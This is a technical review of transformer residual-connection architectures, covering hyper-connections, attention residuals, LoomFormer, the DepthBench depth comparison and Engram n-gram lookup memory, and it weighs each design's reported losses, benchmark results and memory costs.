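The last row, where the read weights are fixed and only the write weights are learned, is relevant to residual dilution. The model can rescale each new output, but every later sublayer receives the same result. This lowered the loss by only 0.002, compared with 0.018 when the read weights were learned too. If the main problem were that some updates are too small, rescaling them should have helped more. This suggests that the benefit comes from letting different sublayers read different mixtures, though the test isn't decisive because the write weights can't exceed 2 and late updates might need more than that.

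Leaving out the mixing also seems safer. Zhang and colleagues trained models of 230 billion parameters at ten times the normal learning rate. The size of the gradients spiked to about 1.9 million with mHC, while the versions without mixing stayed stable. Tencent's Hy4 preview already uses hyper-connections without mixing.

Zhang and colleagues' version, SimpleHC, drops the mixing and computes the weights for four sublayers at once, which saves time. At 30 billion parameters, SimpleHC and mHC both reached a loss of 1.561, compared with 1.579 for the ordinary design. They averaged 63.1 and 62.9 on 14 benchmarks, compared with 59.3 for the ordinary design.

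### Reading earlier layers directly

Without mixing, each output stays in the streams as written. The input to sublayer $j$ then contains the output of an earlier sublayer $k$ with weight $r_j^{\top} w_k$. Hyper-connections therefore indirectly give every sublayer its own weighted sum of earlier outputs. A more direct way is to store the outputs separately and learn the weights.

DenseFormer, from 2024, did this with weights that stay the same for every input. In *DeepCrossAttention* (2025), Heddes, Javanmard and colleagues at Google made the weights depend on the input. Let $v_0$ be the embedding and $v_i$ the output of layer $i$. The input to layer $\ell$ is

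$$x_\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{\ell-1}\big(b_{\ell,i} + \max(0,\ u_\ell^{\top} v_i)\big)\odot v_i$$

where $b_{\ell,i}$ is a learned vector with a separate weight for each entry, and $u_\ell$ is a learned vector that raises the weight of outputs pointing in a similar direction. Training starts with every $b$ equal to 1 and every $u$ equal to 0, which gives the plain sum. Each layer forms three such mixtures, so its queries, keys and values can draw on different depths.

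Heddes and colleagues started from the hypothesis that the plain sum dilutes useful information. To test it, they trained a small network of ten linear layers to reproduce its own input of 100 random numbers. With ordinary residual connections, the network hadn't learned to do this after about 100,000 examples, but with learned weights on the layers, it succeeded after a hundredth as many. This is weak evidence about language models, because the network with learned weights can solve the task by setting the weight of every layer to zero and passing on the input. The experiment also measured only output error, not what happens inside a transformer.

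DeepCrossAttention reportedly matched a standard transformer's quality up to three times faster, with about 0.2% more parameters. That speed-up is a best case rather than a typical result. The same figure appears at the top of Google Research's November 2026 post, *Supercharging transformer residual connections*.

MUDDFormer, also from 2025, computes its weights with a small MLP at each position and forms four separate mixtures. This is more flexible than using one weighted sum per sublayer, but also more complex.

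### Attention over depth

The Kimi Team's *Attention Residuals* (2026) takes its mechanism from an analogy with attention over tokens. Recurrent networks, which transformers replaced, compress all the earlier tokens into one running state, whereas attention gives each token direct access to the earlier ones. The residual stream similarly compresses the outputs of all the earlier layers into one vector, so the Kimi Team applied attention across layers too. The paper also cites residual dilution and the pruning results of Gromov and colleagues as motivation.

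In attention residuals (AttnRes), $v_i$ is the output of sublayer $i$, $v_0$ is again the embedding, and each sublayer $\ell$ has one learned query vector $q_\ell$:

$$x_\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{\ell-1}\alpha_{i\to\ell}\,v_i,\qquad \alpha_{i\to\ell} = \frac{\exp\big(q_\ell^{\top}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{\ell-1}\exp\big(q_\ell^{\top}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_j)\big)}$$

The query is the same for every text, but the weights still depend on the text through the outputs $v_i$.

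Suppose the second entry of each vector represents "French landmark". The embedding is (2, 0), sublayer 1 adds (0, 1) and sublayer 2 adds (3, 0). Sublayer 3 needs the landmark signal and has the query (0, 2).

| Source | Vector | After RMSNorm | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (2, 0) | (1.41, 0) | 0 | 5.3% |
| Sublayer 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1.41) | 2.83 | 89.4% |
| Sublayer 2 | (3, 0) | (1.41, 0) | 0 | 5.3% |

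After normalisation, the plain sum (5, 1) becomes (1.39, 0.28), so the landmark signal is weak. The weighted mix (0.26, 0.89) becomes (0.40, 1.36), so the landmark signal dominates.

All queries start at zero, so each sublayer initially receives an equally weighted average of its sources. This average points in the same direction as their sum, and normalisation removes the difference in length, so at the start of training every sublayer receives the same input as in an ordinary transformer. The Kimi Team found that starting from zero prevents unstable training.

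The full version must keep every earlier output available. Block AttnRes keeps fewer by summing the outputs within each block of sublayers and applying attention only to these sums. In a model with 128 sublayers and blocks of 16, sublayer 70 would have 70 sources in the full version but only six in the block version: the embedding, the sums of the four completed blocks, and the sum so far in its own block.

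### Results from small models to 48 billion parameters

The Kimi Team trained mixture-of-experts models of five sizes, using the same settings for all designs at each size. They had chosen those settings for the ordinary design, so the comparison, if anything, favours that baseline. The last column is for mHC-lite, a simplified form of mHC.

| Active parameters (millions) | Tokens (billions) | Ordinary | Block AttnRes | Full AttnRes | mHC-lite |
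|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 194 | 38.7 | 1.931 | 1.909 | 1.899 | 1.906 |
| 241 | 45.4 | 1.895 | 1.875 | 1.874 | 1.869 |
| 296 | 62.1 | 1.829 | 1.809 | 1.804 | 1.807 |
| 436 | 87.9 | 1.766 | 1.746 | 1.737 | 1.747 |
| 528 | 119.0 | 1.719 | 1.693 | 1.692 | 1.694 |

The Kimi Team fitted curves to these losses and estimates that an ordinary model would need 1.25 times as much compute to match Block AttnRes. All three new designs beat the ordinary model by much more than they differ from one another.

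In tests on the 436-million-parameter model, full AttnRes lowered the loss from 1.766 to 1.737. When the weights over earlier outputs were constant instead of depending on the input, the loss was 1.749, so more than half of the gain remained. DenseFormer also uses constant weights, but its loss of 1.767 was no better than the baseline. The Kimi Team takes this as evidence that weights need to depend on the input, but the AttnRes result with constant weights suggests that something else explains much of DenseFormer's failure.

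Access to distant sublayers seems essential. When each sublayer could read only the embedding and the eight most recent outputs, the loss was 1.764, almost the same as the baseline. This is surprising because the trained weights are usually highest for the output just before. Evidently, a source can matter a lot even if its average weight is small. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) similarly found that average weights in Block AttnRes are a poor guide to causal importance.

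For the largest test, the Kimi Team used the 48-billion-parameter architecture of *Kimi Linear*. Raschka explains in *Attention Residuals* that the team trained two models from scratch, one with ordinary residual connections and one with Block AttnRes. Each model had 54 sublayers in nine blocks and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Benchmark | Ordinary | Block AttnRes |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 36.9 | 44.4 |
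| Math | 53.5 | 57.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 59.1 | 62.2 |
| TriviaQA | 69.9 | 71.8 |
| BBH | 76.3 | 78.0 |
| MMLU | 73.5 | 74.6 |
| GSM8K | 81.7 | 82.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge questions) | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Average of all 15 benchmarks | 68.9 | 70.8 |

The Kimi Team points out that the largest gains are on tasks with several steps of reasoning, as we'd expect if later layers could build more easily on earlier results. But GSM8K, whose school maths problems also take several steps, rose by only 0.7 points. The biggest gain is on GPQA-Diamond, which has only 198 questions, and the team trained each model only once.

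A separate group reported similar benefits. In tests on models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) found that Block AttnRes lowered the loss by about 0.017 and raised GSM8K accuracy by 4.9 points. This makes it harder to explain why Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy dropped with attention residuals. Lack of tuning doesn't obviously explain the drop, since the Kimi Team didn't tune its scaling tests for AttnRes either.

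It is unclear whether AttnRes repaired the dilution. In the ordinary 48-billion-parameter model, layer outputs grew steadily with depth. With Block AttnRes, they grew only within each block and then dropped back, and gradients were more even across layers. But the weights add up to one, so a sublayer's input can never be longer than its longest source vector. The smaller vectors are therefore mostly a consequence of the formula and don't show that later layers do more useful work.

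A better sign comes from a comparison of 25 model shapes with equal compute and active parameters. AttnRes had the lower loss for every shape. Its best model had a loss of 1.802, compared with 1.847 for the best ordinary model, and was deeper and narrower. Models with AttnRes apparently benefit more from extra layers, although the Kimi Team notes that deeper models are slower because their layers must run one after another.

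Kimi K3 replaces ordinary residual connections with attention residuals, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Several other parts of its architecture are new, as in DeepSeek-V4.

### Memory and speed

These designs add few parameters and little arithmetic, but they move more data between a chip's memory and its processing units, which often limits speed. The table shows how many vectors of the usual length a model reads or writes per token at each sublayer, outside the attention and MLP units. The figures are for four streams in the parallel-stream designs, and for 128 sublayers in eight blocks in the designs that use attention over layers.

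| Design | Vectors moved | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual stream | 3 | |
| mHC, simple implementation | 34 | |
| mHC, optimised | 18 | 6.7% to 27% |
| SimpleHC | 9 | 2.4% to 6.3% |
| Full AttnRes | 24 | |
| Block AttnRes | 5.5 | under 4% |

The Kimi Team compares its 5.5 with 34 for mHC, which overstates the difference. DeepSeek's implementation of mHC combines several steps so that intermediate results don't have to go through memory, and Zhang and colleagues give a figure of 18 for such a version.

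The 6.7% is DeepSeek's own measurement. Zhang and colleagues measured about 7% for models with vectors of 6,144 entries and 27% for models with 1,024. Wider models spend a larger share of their time on attention and MLPs, so the extra traffic matters less. mHC could therefore slow a small laboratory's models considerably, even though it slows a large laboratory's models only a little.

Block AttnRes slows text generation by less than 2%. It also has to store the block totals while processing a prompt, which takes 15 GB for 128,000 tokens and eight blocks. Splitting the totals across several chips reduces that to about 1.9 GB per chip, and processing the prompt in pieces brings it below 0.3 GB.

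The full version can also use more memory in training. Large runs usually save only the input to each layer and recompute the rest when they need it for the gradients. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* explains that a simple implementation of Full AttnRes has to save three vectors per layer instead of one, while the block version can be implemented so that it saves only one.

Heddes and colleagues reduce the number of stored vectors differently. Their models gave the most weight to the embedding and the few layers just before the current one, so they store those outputs separately and add up everything in between. If they keep the two preceding layers separate, each layer combines at most four vectors, however deep the model is. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) and *Depth Memory* (2026) also address the overhead of storing every earlier output. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) instead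 examines which vectors a sublayer should attend to.

### Rewiring heads at each token

AttnRes treats a sublayer's output as a single unit, although an attention sublayer may contain dozens of heads with different functions. *Rewirable Circuits in Transformers with Loom Attention* (Yuan, November 2026) introduced LoomFormer, which works with individual heads. Before a head attends to other tokens, it attends to the outputs of earlier heads at its own position and uses the result to form its query, key and value.

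In a standard transformer, the connections between heads in a circuit depend on fixed matrices. In the induction circuit, for example, the second head always takes its key from the subspace where the previous-token head wrote. A head in LoomFormer could take its key from that head at one token and from a different head at the next, so the connections in a circuit can change with the text.

Storing every head's output separately would take a lot of memory, so LoomFormer compresses these outputs into one matrix per token. It uses the same kind of gated linear attention as some long-context models, but runs it up through the layers instead of along the text. The matrix serves as a second residual stream alongside the ordinary one, with one stream handling control and the other handling content.

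Yuan reports that LoomFormer matches standard transformers trained with over three times as much compute, and models using hyper-connections, mHC, MUDDFormer or AttnRes trained with about 1.7 to 2.8 times as much. In one comparison of models trained on 300 billion tokens, adding LoomFormer's design to Pythia-2.8B improved average benchmark performance about 1.6 times as much as mHC did. The resulting model matched Pythia-12B, which has over four times as many parameters, on prompts with no examples and beat it on prompts with five.

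Of these designs, LoomFormer is conceptually the closest to circuit research, since it builds on the idea that attention heads read one another's outputs. But that idea is a general description of how transformers work, not a measurement showing that fixed connections cause a particular error.

If the figures are accurate, LoomFormer's gain is far larger than the 1.25-fold saving for Block AttnRes. LoomFormer reportedly needs 2% more arithmetic, but that is a poor guide to its speed. mHC adds less than 1% to the arithmetic, yet it lengthened training by up to 27% in Zhang and colleagues' tests. LoomFormer also has a second stream to read and write.

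## A controlled comparison of ten designs

LayerNorm Scaling, hyper-connections and attention residuals were all designed, at least in part, to make better use of a model's layers. A lower loss doesn't show that they do, and they were tested with different data, training settings and model shapes. DepthBench, which Wang and colleagues released in September 2026, trains ten designs under the same conditions and measures how much their later layers matter.

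### Trading width for depth

Adding layers also adds parameters, so a deeper model may do better just because it is larger. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues made their deeper models narrower. A model with $L$ layers, vectors of length $d$ and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens has about

$$N \approx 12Ld^2 + 2Vd$$

parameters, where the second term covers the embedding and output matrices. The main test used seven shapes with about 400 million parameters each, including these four:

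| Layers | Vector length | Parameters in the layers (millions) | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,216 | 284 | 407 |
| 24 | 1,024 | 302 | 405 |
| 32 | 896 | 309 | 399 |
| 70 | 640 | 345 | 409 |

The ten designs include standard Pre-LN, hyper-connections (HC) and mHC with four streams, and Full and Block AttnRes. LayerNorm Scaling, Sandwich-LN, DeepNorm and KEEL change the normalisation. The tenth, MoDA, lets attention heads also read keys and values from earlier layers. MoDA adds about 12% to the parameters, while the others add roughly 1% or less.

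The team trained each 400-million-parameter model on 8 billion tokens. They tried four learning rates for every design and kept the best. LayerNorm Scaling needed a rate five times as high as most other designs did, so a shared rate would have put it at a disadvantage.

The deeper models have two small advantages. First, more of their parameters are in the layers, because narrower models have smaller embedding and output matrices. As a check, the team also compared Pre-LN, HC and Full AttnRes models with the parameters in the layers held at about 300 million. The deeper HC and AttnRes models still did better, even though they now had fewer total parameters than the shallower ones. Second, deeper models use more arithmetic per training token. By the team's formula, a 32-layer Pre-LN model uses about 7% more than a 16-layer one, and a 70-layer model about 22% more.

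### Which designs benefit from depth

| Design | Loss with 16 layers | Loss with 32 layers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 2.759 | 2.782 | +0.023 |
| Full AttnRes | 2.751 | 2.718 | −0.033 |
| HC | 2.729 | 2.699 | −0.030 |

Pre-LN got worse as it became deeper and narrower, despite the extra arithmetic, while HC and Full AttnRes kept improving up to 70 layers. The deeper HC and AttnRes models also generally predicted the correct answers better on tests of coding, science and maths.

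Neither the four normalisation designs nor MoDA benefited steadily from depth. They did best at shallow or intermediate shapes. This fits the disappointing results for LayerNorm Scaling in longer training runs, and suggests that controlling the size of the residual stream isn't enough to make models benefit from depth.

Better use of depth explains only part of the gain from the new residual connections. The best HC model in the table beats the best Pre-LN model by 0.060, but HC already leads by 0.030 with 16 layers, so half of its advantage does not come from extra depth. Depth matters much more for Full AttnRes, which leads Pre-LN by only 0.008 with 16 layers but by 0.041 when each design has its better shape.

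A design can also do well without benefiting from great depth. Block AttnRes reached 2.715 with 20 layers, slightly better than Full AttnRes with 32, but got worse with more layers, reaching 2.730 with 32. mHC did best with 24 layers.

Extra layers help a standard transformer if its width stays the same. In *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026), standard models with vectors of 512 entries had a loss of 3.473 with 8 layers, 3.322 with 16, 3.179 with 32 and 3.056 with 64, as they grew from 70 to 202 million parameters. DepthBench shows only that, at the model size tested, Pre-LN gains less from added layers than it loses from reduced width.

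AttnRes may also have a limit on how deep a model can usefully be for its vector length. In the equal-compute comparison of 25 shapes in *Attention Residuals*, the best model's vector length was about 45 times its number of layers. Its loss was 1.802, compared with 1.877 at a ratio of 15. In DepthBench, Full AttnRes was still improving with depth at a ratio of 9. Some of this difference may come from the extra arithmetic in DepthBench's deeper models, or from the use of mixture-of-experts models in *Attention Residuals*.

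### Do the later layers matter more?

Wang and colleagues skipped and swapped layers in the 32-layer models. The table gives the share of layer pairs above each threshold, leaving out the first quarter of each model.

| Design | Causal score above 0.45 | Permutation score above 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | about 1% | about 8% |
| Full AttnRes | about 16% | about 46% |
| HC | about 7% | about 35% |

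Each model has roughly 280 pairs, so the causal shares come to about 3 pairs for Pre-LN, 45 for Full AttnRes and 20 for HC. Like Pre-LN, the normalisation designs and MoDA had very few strong causal scores. The causal scores are much better evidence of a repair than the loss alone, because the team applied the same test to old and new designs of the same size, trained on the same data.

However, the scores don't rank the designs by quality. HC had a lower loss than Full AttnRes but fewer than half as many strong causal pairs. When the team deleted single layers and tested the models on simple science questions, HC behaved much like Pre-LN. In both, removing the first layer did great damage, but removing most later ones did little. Full AttnRes depended on a wider range of layers, including the last. HC's later layers seem to influence one another more than Pre-LN's do, without being individually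 more necessary.

The permutation scores are also harder to interpret for the new designs. Each layer in HC and AttnRes has learned which earlier outputs to read. Swapping two layers disrupts this routing, so the loss can rise even if the layers' own computations could run in either order. Angular distances have a similar problem. For AttnRes, they are measured between the mixtures that successive layers read, which can differ just because the mixing weights differ.

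So the scores show that later layers depend more on one another in both designs, but they don't show that this dependence lowers the loss. Training several versions of AttnRes, each able to read back over a different number of layers, could test this. If stronger dependence helps, the loss should fall as the causal scores rise.

### Block AttnRes: early layers that ignore one another

The two lower-overhead variants, Block AttnRes and mHC, are the ones used in the largest models, so it matters why they gained less from depth. Wang and colleagues looked for a different cause in each.

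In the first block of a Block AttnRes model, no blocks have been completed, so a layer can read only the embedding and the running total of its own block. The trained models gave that total almost no weight, so the early layers took their input almost entirely from the embedding and made little use of the output of the layers just before them. This pattern lasted for 2 layers in the 16-layer model, 5 in the 24-layer model and 8 in the 32-layer model.

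Later layers can still read the outputs of these layers as part of a block total. But eight layers that all read the embedding work in parallel, so together they provide only one step of computation. This leaves a 32-layer model with at most 25 successive steps.

This probably isn't the full explanation. By the same count, the 24-layer model has 20 steps and the 16-layer model has 15, so deeper models still gain steps, but fewer for the width they give up. Block length doesn't fully explain the stretch either. Every model had eight blocks, so the first block ended after 2 layers in the 16-layer model, 3 in the 24-layer model and 4 in the 32-layer model. In the 32-layer model, the early layers ignored recent outputs for twice the length of the first block.

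The diagnosis suggests saving the first few layers' outputs separately and grouping only the later layers into blocks. Another option is to guarantee the running total a minimum weight in the early layers. To test these changes, someone could train 32-layer models with and without them on DepthBench's data, then check whether the early layers now read one another's outputs and whether the loss falls below the 20-layer model's 2.715. If the early layers do read one another's outputs but the loss stays at 2.730, the stretch wasn't causing the higher loss.

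An existing result suggests the gain could be small. In the Kimi Team's tests on a 16-layer model, blocks of four sublayers and blocks of two gave the same loss, 1.746, and neither matched Full AttnRes, although shorter blocks make earlier outputs available sooner. But this repair can do little for a 16-layer model, since the stretch in DepthBench's 16-layer model was only two layers long.

### mHC: streams that become too similar

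The averaging that keeps mHC's signal from exploding also makes the streams more alike each time it is applied. Take the streams A = (2, 0) and B = (0, 1), and suppose that each sublayer moves a tenth of each stream into the other. Their mean stays at (1, 0.5), while the difference between them shrinks by a fifth at each sublayer. After ten sublayers that write nothing new, A is (1.11, 0.45) and B is (0.89, 0.55). Later sublayers can still read from either stream, but they get nearly the same old content from both.

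To measure the effect in trained models, Wang and colleagues multiplied together all the mixing matrices that the streams pass through. They then computed the product's effective rank from its singular values $\sigma_i$, which give the factors by which it stretches or shrinks different combinations of the streams:

$$r = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

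With four streams, $r$ is 4 if the product preserves all their differences equally and 1 if it preserves only one combination of the streams. It was 1.44 to 1.65 for mHC and 2.53 to 2.81 for HC. In the 32-layer mHC model, the contents carried up from earlier layers pointed in almost the same direction in all four streams.

Other researchers have reported what looks like the opposite problem. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) found that trained mHC matrices stay close to the identity matrix, which doesn't mix the streams. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (2026) found the same beyond the earliest layers. It also found that models use their streams unevenly, and that in models with two streams, one dominated both reading and writing.

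Both findings can be true, because small amounts of mixing compound. If each of four streams keeps 97% of its content and takes 1% from each of the others, the differences between them shrink by only 4% per sublayer. Over the 64 sublayers of a 32-layer model, they shrink by 93%.

*cmHC* (2026) provides some evidence that mixing does more harm in deeper models. It forced every stream to take at least 10% from each of the others at every sublayer. With 12 sublayers, this made practically no difference to the loss on one of its two datasets. With 48 sublayers, it raised the loss from 3.195 to 3.217. The deeper models were also larger, so depth may not be the only reason. Four streams with no mixing did about as well as mHC at every size.

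Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *oHC*, changing only the mixing matrix. They compared mHC's averaging to no mixing and to rotations, which mix the streams without shrinking their differences. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 3.9 billion parameters, 0.4 billion of them active, on 73 billion tokens. They then measured how badly each model predicted the correct answers on 16 benchmarks, in bits per byte.

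| Design | Average cosine between streams | Training loss | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual stream | | 1.841 | 1.092 |
| Averaging (mHC) | 0.81 | 1.820 | 1.080 |
| No mixing | 0.66 | 1.819 | 1.072 |
| Rotation | 0.18 | 1.803 | 1.053 |

The less similar the streams were, the better the model did. The difference between averaging and no mixing could be due to chance, since two runs that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of 0.006 bits per byte. Rotation's advantage is clearly larger than that.

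This supports the diagnosis, with two reservations. First, Guo and colleagues started mHC's training with all streams mixed equally, which is the worst case for keeping them apart, but Wang and colleagues started close to no mixing and their streams still became similar. Second, the models in *oHC* had only 12 layers, so we can't tell from them whether rotation restores the benefit of depth.

An experiment that combines the two studies would settle this. It would train four-stream models with 16, 24 and 32 layers at 400 million parameters, changing only the mixing matrix at each depth. If averaging is the problem, models with rotation or no mixing should keep improving beyond 24 layers, while mHC should not. The existing comparison of HC with mHC can't show whether averaging is the problem, because mHC also forces its read and write weights to be positive.

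### From 400 million parameters to the largest models

HC, the clearest winner in DepthBench at 400 million parameters, was less reliable at larger sizes. At 500 million, gradients exploded in the shallowest HC model. At 1.6 billion, HC no longer improved clearly with depth, although Full AttnRes did. The team suspects that the learning rate caused this, because it used a single rate for all the designs at that size and HC is particularly sensitive to the rate.

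*Depth Memory*, which shares two authors with DepthBench, tested another design in the same way. It keeps the ordinary residual stream and adds a separate fixed-size memory from which each layer can retrieve earlier outputs. At 1.6 billion parameters, this design had lower perplexity than the published DepthBench results at all three shapes, and it improved steadily with depth. Full AttnRes stores every earlier output, but these results suggest that a model can benefit from depth without doing so.

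The study also trained models of 400 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, about six times as many as in DepthBench. It tuned the learning rate for each design but used only one shape. Perplexity was 12.73 for Pre-LN, 12.35 for Full AttnRes, 12.23 for mHC and 12.12 for Block AttnRes. An engineer who chose a design only for its response to depth could therefore end up with higher perplexity than another design would give.

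A deeper model needs more computation and memory even when the number of parameters stays the same. Going from 16 to 70 layers raised the number of operations for a 4,096-token prompt from about 3.0 to 4.4 trillion and more than doubled the size of the KV cache. Processing time rose faster than the number of operations, partly because narrow layers use a chip less efficiently. Full AttnRes used the most memory, and HC took the most time.

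These drawbacks help explain why DeepSeek-V4 uses mHC and Kimi K3 uses Block AttnRes, even though these variants gained less from depth. The models' developers needed stable training and manageable memory use, and both variants still beat Pre-LN in matched tests. Block AttnRes also nearly matched full AttnRes at the largest size where the Kimi Team compared them.

Kimi K3 isn't especially deep and narrow either. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* reports that it has 93 layers and vectors of 7,168 entries, a width-to-depth ratio of 77, which is almost the same as in DepthBench's shallowest shape. But K3 groups those layers into just eight blocks of about 12 each. If its early layers also make no use of one another's output until the first block is complete, K3 wastes more successive steps than any model in DepthBench. Researchers could check this without any training by recording how much weight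 K3's first dozen layers give to their running total.

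## Early layers that reassemble known phrases: lookup memory

In Block AttnRes models, the first layers may waste depth by not using one another's output. The first layers of a standard transformer do build on one another, but some of that work looks unnecessary. They take several steps to combine the tokens of a familiar name into one meaning, although the result is nearly the same every time. DeepSeek's Engram, introduced in January 2026, looks up such phrases in a table instead.

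### How a name comes together

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to make a model describe its own internal vectors in words. The method copies the stream vector at one token into a position in a different prompt, which leads the model to describe whatever is at that position. The table shows descriptions of the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales", as reproduced in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced Engram.

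| Layer | What the model describes |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title held by queens |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana, Princess of Wales |

With "Alexander the Great", the descriptions similarly passed through "Great Britain" and "the Great Depression" before they reached Alexander.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the layers that run after the copying can add information, so the original vector may not contain everything in the description. The six layers also aren't necessarily wasted, because each has many heads and MLP neurons, and while some identify who "Wales" refers to, others can do something else. The delay affects only computations that depend on Diana having been identified.

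MLPs probably do much of the recognising. In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed that an MLP works as a memory of keys and values. In its simplest form, it computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(k_i^{\top} x)\, v_i$$

where $k_i$ is a row of the first matrix, $v_i$ is a column of the second, and $f$ is the activation function. Each neuron compares the stream with its key and, if they match, adds its value. This fits the later finding that middle MLPs recall facts about a subject. But it's an expensive kind of memory, because an MLP compares the stream with every key at every token. A key for "Princess of Wales" also can't match until attention has brought the three words together.

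Meta's memory layers (Berges et al., 2025) are a forerunner of Engram. They add a large store of keys and values to the model, and each token uses only a few entries. They choose those entries by comparing keys with the current stream vector, so they too can look up a name only after earlier layers have assembled it, whereas Engram finds its entries from the text itself.

### How Engram looks up a phrase

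Suppose the model has just read "Princess of Wales", with one token per word.

1. Engram first merges equivalent tokens. A tokenizer gives "Apple" and "apple" different ID numbers, but Engram ignores differences in capitals, accents and spacing. This reduces a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. It takes the last two tokens, "of Wales", and the last three, "Princess of Wales". A sequence of $n$ tokens is called an n-gram.
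3. A hash function turns each n-gram into a row number by fixed arithmetic. Suppose the three IDs are 5, 2 and 7, and the function multiplies them by 3, 5 and 7 to get 15, 10 and 49. It combines these with XOR, which writes a 1 wherever two numbers' binary digits differ, and gets 52. If the table has 11 rows, the remainder of 52 divided by 11 is 8, so this phrase always gets row 8.
4. Engram reads that row and joins it with the rows from its other tables into one vector, $e_t$.

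With about 99,000 merged IDs, there are roughly $10^{15}$ possible three-token phrases, so unrelated phrases have to share rows. Engram therefore keeps eight tables for each phrase length, each with a different hash function. Two phrases that share a row in one table will almost never share a row in all eight.

The row for "Princess of Wales" is the same whether the text is about a royal or a pub with that name. A gate compares the retrieved vector with the stream to decide how much of it to use:

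$$\alpha_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{Norm}(h_t)^{\top}\,\mathrm{Norm}(W_K e_t)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_t = \alpha_t W_V e_t$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the stream vector. Without the learned scales in the normalisation, the fraction equals $\sqrt{d}$ times the cosine between the two vectors. With 2,560 entries, a cosine of 0.1 gives a gate of 0.99 and a cosine of −0.1 gives 0.01, so even a small cosine can open or close the gate.

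A short convolution, similar to a Canon layer, then mixes the outputs of nearby positions. Engram adds the result to the stream before the layer's attention sublayer. In a model with several parallel streams, such as one that uses mHC, each stream has its own gate.

In the motivating example, a three-token lookup at "Wales" can find the title but not the person, because "Diana" is outside those three tokens. The lookup could bring the model roughly to the stage it otherwise reaches at layer 5, but other parts of the model still have to identify which princess the text refers to.

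The row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can fetch the rows from its ordinary memory while the first layer runs. When Cheng and colleagues stored a table of 100 billion parameters this way, the model generated text at most 2.8% more slowly.

### Experts or memory?

A mixture-of-experts model leaves most of its parameters idle for each token. Cheng and colleagues tested how best to divide these idle parameters between experts and lookup tables, while keeping the numbers of total and active parameters the same. In a model with 9.9 billion parameters, the loss was 1.7248 with experts alone and 1.7109 with about a fifth of the idle parameters in tables. Moving more parameters to the tables raised the loss. With about 60% in tables, the model did about as well as with none. A model with 5.7 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

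The experts-only model had 99 experts, so the last fifth of them may have added little. A table was a better use of those parameters, but the result doesn't show why.

The team then trained two larger models, each with 26.7 billion parameters, 3.8 billion of them active, on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. The Engram model had 55 routed experts instead of 72, and used the freed parameters for 5.7 billion parameters of lookup tables, which it read at layers 2 and 15 of 30. Its validation loss was 1.622, compared with 1.634 for the other model.

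| Benchmark | Experts only | With Engram | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCPM (classical Chinese poetry) | 79.6 | 87.1 | 7.5 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 3.7 |
| DROP (reading) | 55.7 | 59.0 | 3.3 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
| PopQA (facts, many of them obscure) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |

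Cheng and colleagues emphasise that reasoning improved more than knowledge, citing gains of 5.0 points on BBH and 3.4 on MMLU. (The 3.4 in their abstract matches the result for MMLU-Redux, a revised version of MMLU.) This contrast depends on the choice of tests. The average gain is 2.6 points across eight of their knowledge tests and 2.4 across ten tests of reasoning, common sense and maths. Reasoning therefore improved about as much as knowledge, which is still surprising for a table of phrases.

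Engram also helped with long texts. After the team extended both models to about 32,000 tokens, the Engram model scored 97.0% on a test with several recall questions, compared with 84.2% for the baseline, and 87.2% on tracking variables, compared with 77.0%. These figures come from an earlier checkpoint of the Engram model, chosen because its pretraining loss equalled the baseline's. Not every recall test improved, and on one with several similar keys the score was only 89.0%, compared with 88.0%. The team suggests that attention heads have more capacity for distant text when they don't have to join neighbouring words, but it infers this from the scores and not from attention weights.

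### Does lookup free up early layers?

Cheng and colleagues cite the earlier observation about names as a reason for Engram, but the idea had other sources too. Language models used n-grams long before transformers, and a 2025 design called OverEncoding had already added hashed n-gram vectors to a transformer's input embeddings. The account of early layers mainly gives a reason to expect lookup to help with more than recall, because if a table does the work of the first few layers, the model has more layers left for reasoning.

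The logit lens seems to support this, since the Engram models' intermediate predictions were closer to their final predictions than the baseline's were, especially in the early layers. But we would expect that from any table indexed by recent tokens. A row for "Princess of" can directly raise the score of "Wales", so the lens would show an earlier prediction even if later layers did nothing new.

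The team also used CKA to find which baseline layers most resembled each Engram layer, averaging the positions of the five closest matches. Layer 5 of the Engram model corresponded to about layer 12 of the baseline. The measurements covered only the last tokens of named entities, where a phrase table should help most. The averaging exaggerates the shift in the lowest layers. If we compared a model with itself, the five closest matches for layer 1 would probably be layers 1 to 5, which average 3. This effect is too small to explain a shift from 5 to 12, so the similarity is probably real for these tokens.

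Even so, a model whose layers resemble deeper ones may not make good use of the layers it has gained. Like the larger Qwen model that Csordás and colleagues studied, an Engram model might just do the same work in smaller steps.

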